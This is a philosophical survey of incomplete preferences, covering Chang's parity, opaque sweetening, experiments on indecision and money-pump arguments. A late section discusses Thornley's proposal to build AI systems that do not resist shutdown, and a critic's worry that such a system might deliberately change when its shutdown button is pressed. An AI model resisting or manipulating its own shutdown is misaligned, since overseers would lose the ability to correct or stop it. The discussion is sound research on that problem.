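Most of the evidence for preferential gaps comes from choices people actually face, although Aumann doubted completeness partly because of hypothetical ones. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes someone choosing between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, where neither seems better than the other. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one.

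The argument built on such examples, which Chang calls the small-improvement argument, has three premises:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.

If the original careers were equally good, then by premise 2 the better-paid legal career would be better than the philosophical one, which contradicts premise 3. So the original careers are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. If we replace "better than" with "preferred to", this becomes the small-improvement test from the forest and language worlds, and the conclusion is that the person has a preferential gap.

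According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage's 1954 book hints at the argument about preferences, and a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce states it explicitly. Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz applied the argument to value, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The two versions can give different results, because someone might have no preference between two careers even though one is better. The version about preferences is the one that bears on completeness, which is an axiom about preferences.

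### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Perhaps the person doesn't know how the careers compare. Completeness may then still hold, because her attitudes may determine a ranking that she hasn't worked out. The legal scholar Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. If one of the drinks does taste better to her, it is hard to see what more she could learn that would tell her which. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she tried the tea, so Chang adds an example of two dresses that hang side by side in full view.

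Careers are a harder case, because people have less authority about how good a career is than about how a drink tastes. Chang responds with the example of a hiring committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. After long study and discussion, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is better. This makes ignorance a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out, since careful people can overlook things. The coffee case matters more for preferences. It is hard to believe that every lack of preference hides a precise ranking that the person could never discover.

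Chang also has an argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose that a high enough salary would make the legal career better than the philosophical one, a low enough salary would make it worse, and a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

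This argument looks like the sorites paradox, in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair is not bald either. Chang denies that it is a sorites. Others think the resemblance explains the hard cases. According to John Broome, "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, and in a hard case it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Premises 1 and 3 are then indeterminate instead of true, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion.

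On the vagueness view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. If we treat preferences the same way, each method of making them precise gives a complete ranking, so the agent satisfies the completeness axiom even though no single utility function is determinately hers. We can describe her by a set of utility functions, one for each way of making her preferences precise, and she definitely prefers one lottery to another when all of them agree. A multi-utility representation has the same form, so we cannot tell from the mathematics whether Aumann's cocoa drinker, who refuses to name an exact break-even point, has a vague preference or a gap.

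Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, the relation between two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. His argument depends on a "collapsing principle" about comparatives, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* rejects Broome's conclusion and gives a formal model that includes both. Luke Elson defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, because he thinks vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about hard cases. Supporters of the view also argue that it is the simpler explanation, since we have to accept vagueness anyway.

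Chang's own explanation is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. The last is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Chang holds that such a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable with" and so is probably itself a sorites.

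If two options are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so completeness fails in the sense the theorems use. Chang concludes that standard utility functions cannot model such attitudes, and that even incomplete rankings leave out too much, because they don't distinguish parity from incomparability. The distinction doesn't affect the multi-utility theorem, which uses only the relation "at least as good as". It matters to Chang because she believes that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. An agent content with any maximal option doesn't need the options to be comparable.

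Parity between two careers also doesn't imply that anybody has a gap in their preferences. Rabinowicz defines one thing as better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two things as on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either. Everyone could then have complete preferences, with some people preferring law and others philosophy. But parity would remove one reason for calling a gap a mistake, because neither career would be better, so an undecided person wouldn't have overlooked the better one.

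### A gamble between two holidays

Gaps raise a further difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers a lack of preference that persists after "mild sweetening", a small improvement to either option. His puzzle about such preferences is now called opaque sweetening. In the version in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a voucher for a ski holiday and which gets one for a beach holiday. You have a preferential gap between the holidays that $20 would not close. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

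| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski holiday + $20 | Beach holiday + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

Suppose that two utility functions represent your preferences. The first gives skiing 10 and the beach 6, the second gives skiing 6 and the beach 10, and both add 1 for $20. The larger box has an expected utility of 9 on each function and the regular box has 8, so you should prefer the larger box. But if the coin lands heads, the larger box scores (11, 7) and the regular box (6, 10). If it lands tails, they score (7, 11) and (10, 6). Either way, you have no preference between what is in the two boxes, and you know this before you choose.

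In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, you must prefer the box with the added $20. Without the money, the two boxes are the same lottery, because each gives an even chance of either holiday. Independence implies that adding $20 to the ski holiday improves the lottery, and that adding $20 to the beach holiday improves it again. Someone who thinks that you may choose either box must therefore reject independence, transitivity or the assumption, made before any axiom, that only outcomes and their probabilities matter.

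Doody puts the conflict in terms of four principles, which no theory that allows gaps can combine:

- **Neutrality.** You should be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- **Strict Dominance.** You should prefer one option to another if you prefer its outcome in every state.
- **Sensitivity to Sweetening.** When you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to the first you should also prefer to the second.
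- **Never Worse.** You need not prefer one option to another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome.

Neutrality implies that you should be indifferent between the two boxes before the $20 is added. Strict Dominance implies that the larger box is better with the $20 than without it. Sensitivity to Sweetening then implies that the larger box with the $20 is better than the regular box, but under Never Worse you need not prefer it.

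Hare, Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader side with the lottery comparison. Hare argues that every reason to take the regular box is an equally good reason to take the larger one, which also has $20 in it. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) recommends stochastic dominance as the test, even where some outcomes are not comparable. Miriam Schoenfield sides with the state-by-state comparison, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. You can be certain that taking the larger box won't get you a prize you prefer, and Schoenfield worries that requiring you to take it goes beyond what you actually care about, which is ending up with something of greater value.

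*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) gives a counterexample to one principle that could support the state-by-state view, that you may adopt any attitude you know you would have with full information. Suppose one ticket gives a ski holiday plus $20 if a coin lands heads and the holiday alone if it lands tails, and a second ticket does the reverse. You know that you will not be indifferent between the tickets once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now.

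Another way to support it is to treat every state with a gap as neutral, and let the remaining states decide. Francis and Gustafsson answer that this leads to a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three gambles, whose outcomes in those states are:

- first gamble: ski + $20, beach, ski;
- second gamble: ski, ski + $20, beach;
- third gamble: beach, ski, ski + $20.

In the first state you prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second gamble's, and in the other two states there is a gap between their outcomes. So the first gamble beats the second, and by the same reasoning the second beats the third and the third beats the first. A defender of Never Worse could avoid the cycle by claiming only that you *may* choose either box, but would then need a reason for that claim other than the neutrality of gaps.

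Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the larger box. They add a third outcome, a week at home with flu, which is worse than both holidays in every respect you care about, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Ski | Beach | Flu |
| G₂ | Flu | Beach | Ski |
| G₃ | Beach | Flu | Ski |
| G₄ | Beach | Ski | Flu |

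Going from G₁ to G₂ exchanges skiing and flu between two equally likely states. You can compare skiing with flu, so you should be indifferent between the two gambles. The same reasoning applies to the step from G₂ to G₃, which exchanges the beach and flu, and the step from G₃ to G₄, which exchanges skiing and flu. By transitivity, you are indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Both give flu in state 3, and by Savage's sure-thing principle, a state in which two gambles have the same outcome doesn't affect which is better. Without state 3, G₁ and G₄ are the two boxes before the $20 was added. You are therefore indifferent between those boxes, so you should prefer the one with the added $20.

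A defender of the state-by-state view can resist this argument only by giving up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or indifference to exchanges between outcomes that you can compare. Each of these seems more plausible than Never Worse.

It is easy to accept that the larger box has an advantage, since each of its holidays comes with money that the regular box lacks. The multi-utility theory also has odder implications. Francis and Gustafsson describe a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and holidays linearly, you should prefer the certain package to the gamble, even if you don't prefer it to either package the gamble might give you. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another,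 you must prefer at least one outcome of the first to at least one outcome of the second.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Negative Dominance and independence cannot both hold if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and proposes giving up independence. Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance instead. They point out that you care about money and holidays, and the certain package offers more of both on average. If they are wrong, a set of utility functions with expected values is the wrong model for an agent with gaps, because the multi-utility theorem assumes independence. An agent with complete preferences avoids both puzzles, which a supporter of completeness can count in its favour. But the puzzles show only that a theory for agents with gaps has to give up a principle that looked attractive. Never Worse and Negative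 Dominance look less attractive once we ask what the agent cares about.

### Experiments on people

An experimenter who asks people to choose between x and y will always get an answer. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) explains that choices straightforwardly reveal preferences if we assume preferences are complete. Without this assumption, someone who picks x may prefer it, be indifferent, or have a preference gap and have picked x for no particular reason. To detect gaps, experimenters have to let people do something other than choose.

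One way to test for gaps is to let subjects postpone a choice. In *Are preferences complete*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) offered subjects choices between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them put off a decision to a later session at a small cost. Indifferent subjects have no reason to pay, since they would be equally happy with either option now. Some subjects paid, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". But someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait, either because they expect to learn more about those preferences or because they like to keep options open. The experiment is therefore better at distinguishing gaps from indifference than from uncertainty about one's own preferences.

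Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák (2022) found that people who had to choose were less consistent than people who could defer their choices, as we would expect if people who cannot defer choose arbitrarily where their preferences have gaps. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, note some evidence in the same study that subjects were learning their preferences during the experiment, which could also make choices inconsistent.

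Nielsen and Rigotti (2024) let subjects hand a choice over to an algorithm, which avoids having to assume how someone with a gap in preference behaves when forced to choose. Halevy and colleagues object that the payments did not guarantee that honest answers were in the subjects' interest, and that a subject who actively wanted a random choice could not teach the algorithm to make one.

Another approach is to look for a range of ties. Suppose you compare a bet with a lottery for the same prize, and the experimenter gradually raises the lottery's chance of winning. As in the small-improvement argument, but with probability in place of salary, indifference can cover only a single probability, while a gap can cover an interval. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how incomplete someone's beliefs are by the width of this interval. Similarly, they measure incomplete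 tastes by the range of sure payments that a person can't rank against a lottery with known probabilities. If you prefer the lottery to any sum below $40 and prefer any sum above $55 to the lottery, your gap is $15 wide. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that would find such ranges by letting subjects defer some choices on a list.

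In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl asked subjects to choose between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours and lotteries with known probabilities. Subjects could also let chance decide between the two, and many did so over a range of lottery probabilities. About half of the subjects behaved as predicted by a variant of the economist Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences, in which an agent has several probability distributions instead of one. Cettolin and Riedl report that mistakes, distorted perception of probabilities and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern.

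Subjects might have let chance decide because they liked to hedge, which is compatible with complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl therefore measured how much subjects would pay for the random choice, and treated refusing to pay anything as a sign of a gap in preference. The estimate of one half depends on that interpretation. Agranov and Ortoleva studied lotteries with known probabilities and also found that many subjects randomised over wide ranges, but they left open whether the cause was hedging or incompleteness.

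Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two causes. Subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, and everyone who bet correctly won the same prize. For each shape, they stated the chance of winning at which they would switch from the bet to a lottery. They could give an interval instead of a single number, and if the lottery's chance of winning fell inside it, they received the bet or the lottery with equal probability. They then chose between the two bets or mixed them in any proportion. An expected utility maximiser would give two single numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and would mix the bets only if both numbers were 0.5.

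A subject might give the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for both shapes. For each shape, she takes an even mixture of the bet on that shape and a lottery with a 0.54 chance of winning instead of the lottery alone. The mixture with the bet on the left shape wins with probability 0.77 if the left shape is larger and 0.27 if it is not. With the bet on the right shape, these probabilities are reversed. If her preferences are complete, her choices imply that each mixture is at least as good as the lottery. Someone who likes hedging should then find an even combination of the two mixtures at least as good as the lottery too. But this combination wins with probability 0.52 whichever shape is larger, which is worse than 0.54 for anyone who wants the prize. If her preferences are incomplete, there is no contradiction, because taking the mixture shows only that she didn't prefer the lottery.

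Many of the choices that Halevy and colleagues observed fitted expected utility. The others were often incompatible even with this very general class of complete preferences, and many subjects made such choices in some rounds but not in others. Subjects also tended to spend longer on the rounds in which they gave an interval, which suggests that they weren't being careless. This is the best evidence that some apparent gaps are real, but it concerns beliefs. The subjects all wanted more money and were unsure only about the sizes of the shapes, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. The studies by Danan and Ziegelmeyer and by Agranov and Ortoleva are closer to the kind of gap in the career example, but their results are easier to explain in other ways.

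Indifference is common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 138 subjects 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function with at least one real tie, and typically more than three. Counting every hesitation as a gap would therefore exaggerate how incomplete preferences are.

Inconsistent answers are even harder to interpret. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But people who are indifferent or make mistakes might also switch. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites experiments in which people's answers depended on how the options were worded, or on whether they chose between two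 options directly or said what would make them equal. It suggests that these people had no clear preference to report. Alternatively, they may have had a clear preference each time, but one that changed with the wording.

The small-improvement test assumes transitivity, and the newest data cast doubt on that assumption. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds signs of both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same experiment, and says that nobody has yet built a model that allows both and has the form shared by standard theories of risk. Hara, Ok and Riella's theorem for preferences that satisfy independence alone seems to come close, but it still needs testing against data.

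Even if we knew exactly how many people have gaps, we would not know whether rationality permits them. Plenty of people violate independence, and its defenders call this a mistake. A defender of completeness can say the same about gaps, though that reply would be less convincing if people kept their gaps after someone had pointed them out and explained the case for filling them. Experimenters who pay subjects according to their choices can also offer only what they can deliver, such as bets, holidays and consumer goods, and they cannot deliver a world with a different past. If people have gaps even between two bets on the size of a shape, they probably have them between remote possible worlds as well, but no experiment of this kind can check that extrapolation.

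## Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses over a series of choices

The main argument that preferential gaps are a mistake, even if many people have them, is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) offers such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

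Gustafsson requires the agent to know from the start which offers it will face, because losing money to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. His introductory example uses cyclic preferences. In 1955, a dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate with the full professorship prefers the assistant post because it pays much more. She prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because in each case she gains prestige for slightly less pay. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges she has her original contract and $60 less.

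If she knows the offers in advance, she can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards from the last one. But Gustafsson reorders the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean first offers her the full professorship for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that too, she chooses between the assistant post and the full professorship. At the last step she would take the assistant post. So at the second step she is choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. At the first step, therefore, refusing would get her the associate post, so she pays. She could have had the full professorship for free by refusing both offers and then choosing it, but at each step she strictly prefers a different choice.

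### A loss that the agent could avoid

A preferential gap produces a weaker kind of money pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose someone has an offer of a legal job, A. She has a preferential gap between A and a philosophy job, B, and another between B and A−, the same legal job with $1,000 less in salary. She can exchange A for B, and then B for A−. She may make the first exchange because she doesn't prefer A to B, and the second because she doesn't prefer B to A−. She then has A−, although she prefers A and could have kept it.

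She can avoid this loss without acting against her preferences. She could keep A, or exchange it for B and stop there, and either way she wouldn't end up with something worse than another available option. The dean's candidate could avoid the loss only by acting against a strict preference.

Some writers claim that theorems prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to losses of this kind. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about trades or losses. The complete class theorem shows that any policy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated by another, but it assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences about what to do in each set of circumstances. One can also prove that an agent has no preference cycles if it names a price for every switch between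 possible worlds and cannot be money-pumped, but an agent that names a price for every switch already has complete preferences. The case against incomplete preferences therefore has to rest on premises about rationality, which someone could reject.

### Why permission might be enough

Gustafsson supplies such premises. One is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. An agent who has B and can exchange it for A− has no preference between them, so on this principle she may make the exchange whatever happened earlier. Another premise is that any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice. Exchanging A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole, because the agent knowingly ends up with less than she could have had. Since the second exchange is not irrational, the first must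 be.

By this reasoning, an agent that can either take A or go on to a choice between B and A− must take A as a precaution.

The rule can require a person to choose an option that would otherwise only be permitted. Let A−− be the legal job with $2,000 less and B− be the philosophy job with $1,000 less, and suppose the person has a preferential gap between every version of the legal job and every version of the philosophy job. She faces up to four choices.

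| Choice | She can take | Or go on to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Choice 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Choice 3 |
| 3 | B | Choice 4 |
| 4 | B− or A | – |

At choice 3, going on leads to a choice between B− and A, so the rule of precaution requires her to take B. At choice 2, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B, and may take either. At choice 1, going on leads in effect to a choice between A−− and B, so the rule requires her to take A−. But A would have been available if she had gone on three times. Gustafsson's own forced money pump also relies on the rule of precaution. He concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational because they can compel an otherwise rational agent to accept a loss.

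The rule itself is hard to accept. It allows the person to exchange her legal job for the philosophy job if no further offer will follow, but not if she knows that someone will later offer her a worse legal job, even though she is free to turn it down. If she is confident that she will refuse the later offer, she is protected just as well as if she kept her original legal job. The rule makes sense only if she cannot rely on herself to refuse, which is the case only if her earlier options have no bearing on what she should do later.

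### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person who has turned down A may keep B but may not exchange it for A−. The policy also removes the compulsion in the four-choice example. If she turns down B at choice 3, she will not take B− at choice 4, so she can count on getting A.

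Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. It would not have turned down X if both Y and Z were worse than X. So if Y is worse than X, Z is not, and the policy requires the agent to take Z. The agent cannot prefer Y to Z, because then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity. It can therefore take Z without acting against any preference.

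The policy prevents the agent from choosing anything worse than an option she turned down earlier, but it does not ensure that she takes every available improvement. Suppose she has A, can exchange it for B, and could then exchange B for A+, the legal job with $1,000 more. If she keeps A, she follows the policy but misses A+. To avoid this, she has to compare whole plans before she starts.

### Comparing whole plans

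Sami Petersen gives a formal theory of such comparisons in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He wants an agent that never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which is a stronger requirement than never being forced into a loss. His theorems need only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity, under which an agent does not strictly prefer the last option in a chain to the first if each option is at least as good as the next.

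Without full transitivity, choosing a maximal option can give odd results. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, is indifferent between y and z, and has no preference between x and z. Both x and z are maximal, although z is just as good as the inferior y. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposed a stricter rule, strong maximality. The agent first discards every option it ranks below another, then discards any option exactly as good as a discarded one, and continues until it can discard no more. In this example, only x remains. Bradley showed that this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are fully transitive, the stricter rule and the ordinary one select the same options.

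Petersen adapts the rule to series of choices and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At any point, a plan is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available;
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the money pump, the person can initially plan to end up with A, B or A−. She prefers A to A−, so only the plans for A and B are acceptable. Once she has exchanged A for B, only B and A− remain. She has no preference between them, but she keeps B because the plan for A− was unacceptable at the start. If the later offer is A+ instead of A−, the plan to keep A is unacceptable at the start, and she ends up with A+ or B.

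Petersen proves that when an agent knows exactly which choices it will face, a plan is acceptable at the start if and only if the rest of it remains acceptable as the agent carries it out. The agent can therefore reconsider at every step without ending up with something worse than it could have had. The result extends to series that include chance events if the agent has stable preferences and precise probabilities, and values a plan on each of its utility functions by averaging over the plan's outcomes across contingencies. The probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

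An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice does not need this final assumption, but it does need Petersen's second condition. With strong maximality alone, such an agent can still incur losses, because it compares only the options at each step. An agent that carries out its original plan, as in updateless choice, avoids the losses automatically. However, it may have to act against a later preference, which Petersen's rule never requires.

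These theorems rebut the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences make losses unavoidable. They don't show that an agent with gaps will follow Petersen's rule or know what choices are coming. An agent that doesn't know what choices are coming can end up with a worse option, even if its preferences are complete.

### Whether the gaps survive

Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Such a system would prefer one outcome to another only when its shutdown button is pressed at the same time in both, so it would have no reason to give anything up to change when the button is pressed. The proposal would fail if avoiding money pumps made the system behave as though its preferences were complete, a worry Petersen calls trammelling.

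John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Petersen's agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If so, the agent completed its preferences at the outset. Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent's preferences permit from what it picks. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay.

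A later example of Petersen's makes the difference precise. An agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and has a gap between any version of A and any version of B. It takes either A or B+, then also takes either A+ or B, and keeps both items. It won't end up with A and B, because B+ and A+ are better. The three other pairs are all acceptable:

- A and A+;
- B+ and A+;
- B+ and B.

Suppose an agent with complete preferences values each pair at the sum of two utilities. For all three pairs to be equally good, A must have the same utility as B+, and A+ the same utility as B. Since A+ is better than A, B would then be better than B+, which contradicts the agent's preferences. Each pair is the best under some completion, so an observer of a single run could always describe the agent as having complete preferences. But no single completion of this kind permits everything that the agent's incomplete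 preferences permit.

If an agent's choices in every run are consistent with some completion of its preferences, one could argue for building an agent with complete preferences instead, since it would not need a special rule. This is reasonable if avoiding losses is the only aim. But money pump arguments are meant to show that gaps in preferences leave an agent worse off, and an agent with gaps that does just as well does not support that claim. Thornley also cares about the range of choices the agent regards as acceptable, because he wants it to have no reason to favour one shutdown time over another.

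Later options can still reduce this range. Suppose an agent can keep A, or take B and later exchange it for A+. Petersen's rule then no longer permits it to keep A, even though it has no preference between A and B. One of Petersen's critics in the same discussion argued that a system might therefore deliberately change whether its button is pressed, to get something better. Petersen replies that the agent can still end up with either A+ or B, and that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on choice under uncertainty. He had not yet proved how his rule behaves when combined with those conditions, so his theorems on losses do not settle the worry about shutdown.

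Unforeseen offers narrow the range in another way. In the example of the forest and the language, the agent has a gap between B, in which only the language survives, and any lottery L(α) that saves both with a probability α strictly between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose it turns down L(0.65) to keep B and later gets an unexpected offer of L(0.5). It must refuse, because L(0.5) is worse than the L(0.65) it turned down. Of the lotteries within the gap, it can now exchange B only for those with α of 0.65 or more. After enough such refusals, it may act much like an agent with a precise value for B.

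Petersen proves that this narrowing has a limit when there are no chance events and the options fall into classes, such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. However many new offers appear, the agent's choice then stays open between at least as many options as there are classes. But many realistic gaps don't have this structure. For example, the agent with the forest and the language can compare the outcome where both survive with B and with L(0.5), but it cannot compare B with L(0.5). Petersen's weaker result, which does not require classes, is that the choice stays open between options that are mutually incomparable and not worse than any other option. This result covers fewer gaps, and it does not cover the one between B and L(0.5).

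### Whether earlier options should matter

Suppose two people both have the philosophy job and can exchange it for A−. One turned down A to get the job, and the other never had the chance to take A. Under Thornley's policy, the first must keep the job, while the second may keep it or exchange it. Their preferences and available options are the same, so the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability.

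*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* overstates what separability assumes when it argues that separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. An agent could remember its past and rightly treat it as irrelevant. People who finish a dull book because they paid for it make the mistake of honouring sunk costs, and they do so despite preferring to do something else. Thornley's agent uses its past to choose only when it has no preference between its options, so the usual objection to honouring sunk costs does not apply.

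We could try to restore separability by describing outcomes in more detail. If "A−, having turned down A" is a different outcome from "A−", the person might prefer B to it. Gustafsson rejects this. He applies one of Broome's suggested restrictions, which treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he holds that it does here. Thornley's agent doesn't need the finer description, however, because only its policy refers to the past.

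Some agents care how they reached an outcome, and a money pump may not be possible against them. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that money-pump arguments need the same outcome to occur at several points in a series of choices. If an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, and that includes how it chose, the same outcome may be unable to occur twice. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, for which this problem does not arise. A rule that loses money for such an agent would be a poor candidate for a general rule. Petersen's rule passes this test, given his assumptions, so the test does not rule out gaps in preferences.

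The disagreement is about whether to judge choices or plans. Suppose the person who turned down A forgets that she did so. Taking A− would then seem reasonable, and reminding her of A would tell her nothing new about the two jobs she can still have. A defender of separability can ask why the reminder should make any difference. It matters because taking A− would complete a plan that she had reason to reject from the start, while keeping B would not. If rationality requires avoiding such plans, as Gustafsson assumes in his own argument, it seems arbitrary to forbid the agent from using the information needed to avoid them.

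An agent whose choices depend on the past has to keep a record of what it has turned down, or at least of its plan, and pass that record on to anyone who takes over its decisions. With complete preferences and foresight, it could choose well from the remaining options without such a record. Completeness therefore has the practical advantage of saving memory, but this doesn't prove that incomplete preferences are irrational.

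### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth suggested another way for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid money pumps. The agent acts like a committee whose members each have their own utility function. It trades only if every member prefers the new option, so it never exchanges A for B. This rule matches the multi-utility representation.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that the members would do better to agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it for another. Both like cheese least (0) and sausage most (4), but they disagree about the toppings in between.

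| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes trading it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes trading it for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, the committee has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

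This agreement could be unfair if one exchange came up more often than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each concession applies. Suppose John's concession would move 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would move 20 points from anchovy to pepperoni. If John's always applies and David's applies with probability one half, the chance of ending up with anchovy doesn't change. Together, the concessions move 10 points from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility by 0.1.

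Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is possible whenever the committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. They conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences, perhaps at random, and that only preferences a single utility function can represent are stable.

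They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The members ignore future offers when they trade but take them into account when they make the agreement. If they expect different distributions of offers, they may not find an agreement that suits them both, although people with different expectations can sometimes gain by betting with each other. Members who are separate people may also not know each other's valuations, and then even rational traders can fail to make a deal that would benefit both. This problem seems less serious for the utility functions of one agent, because none of them is hidden from the others.

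The larger difficulty is that the committee's losses come from its rule for using vetoes. Thornley replies to *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". This rule stops the committee from trading A for B, even if it could then trade B for A+. Petersen's agent compares the plans and ends up with A+ or B, so it avoids the loss while leaving its preferences between A+ and B incomplete.

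### Two vetoes and a coin

A simpler example shows what the committee gains by planning. The status quo has utility 1 for each of two members, written (1, 1). If a fair coin lands heads, the committee can exchange the status quo for (3, 0), and if it lands tails, for (0, 3). The second member vetoes the exchange after heads, and the first member vetoes it after tails, so the committee always stays at (1, 1). Before the toss, the committee has four plans.

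| Plan | Expected utilities |
|---|---:|
| Refuse both exchanges | (1, 1) |
| Accept only after heads | (2, 0.5) |
| Accept only after tails | (0.5, 2) |
| Accept both exchanges | (1.5, 1.5) |

Accepting both is better for each member than refusing both, so a committee that plans ahead will not refuse both. If the members are separate people, they need an enforceable agreement, because whoever loses the toss would rather keep the status quo. A single agent with these two utility functions does not need one. After heads, it has no preference between (3, 0) and (1, 1), so it can carry out the plan without acting against any preference.

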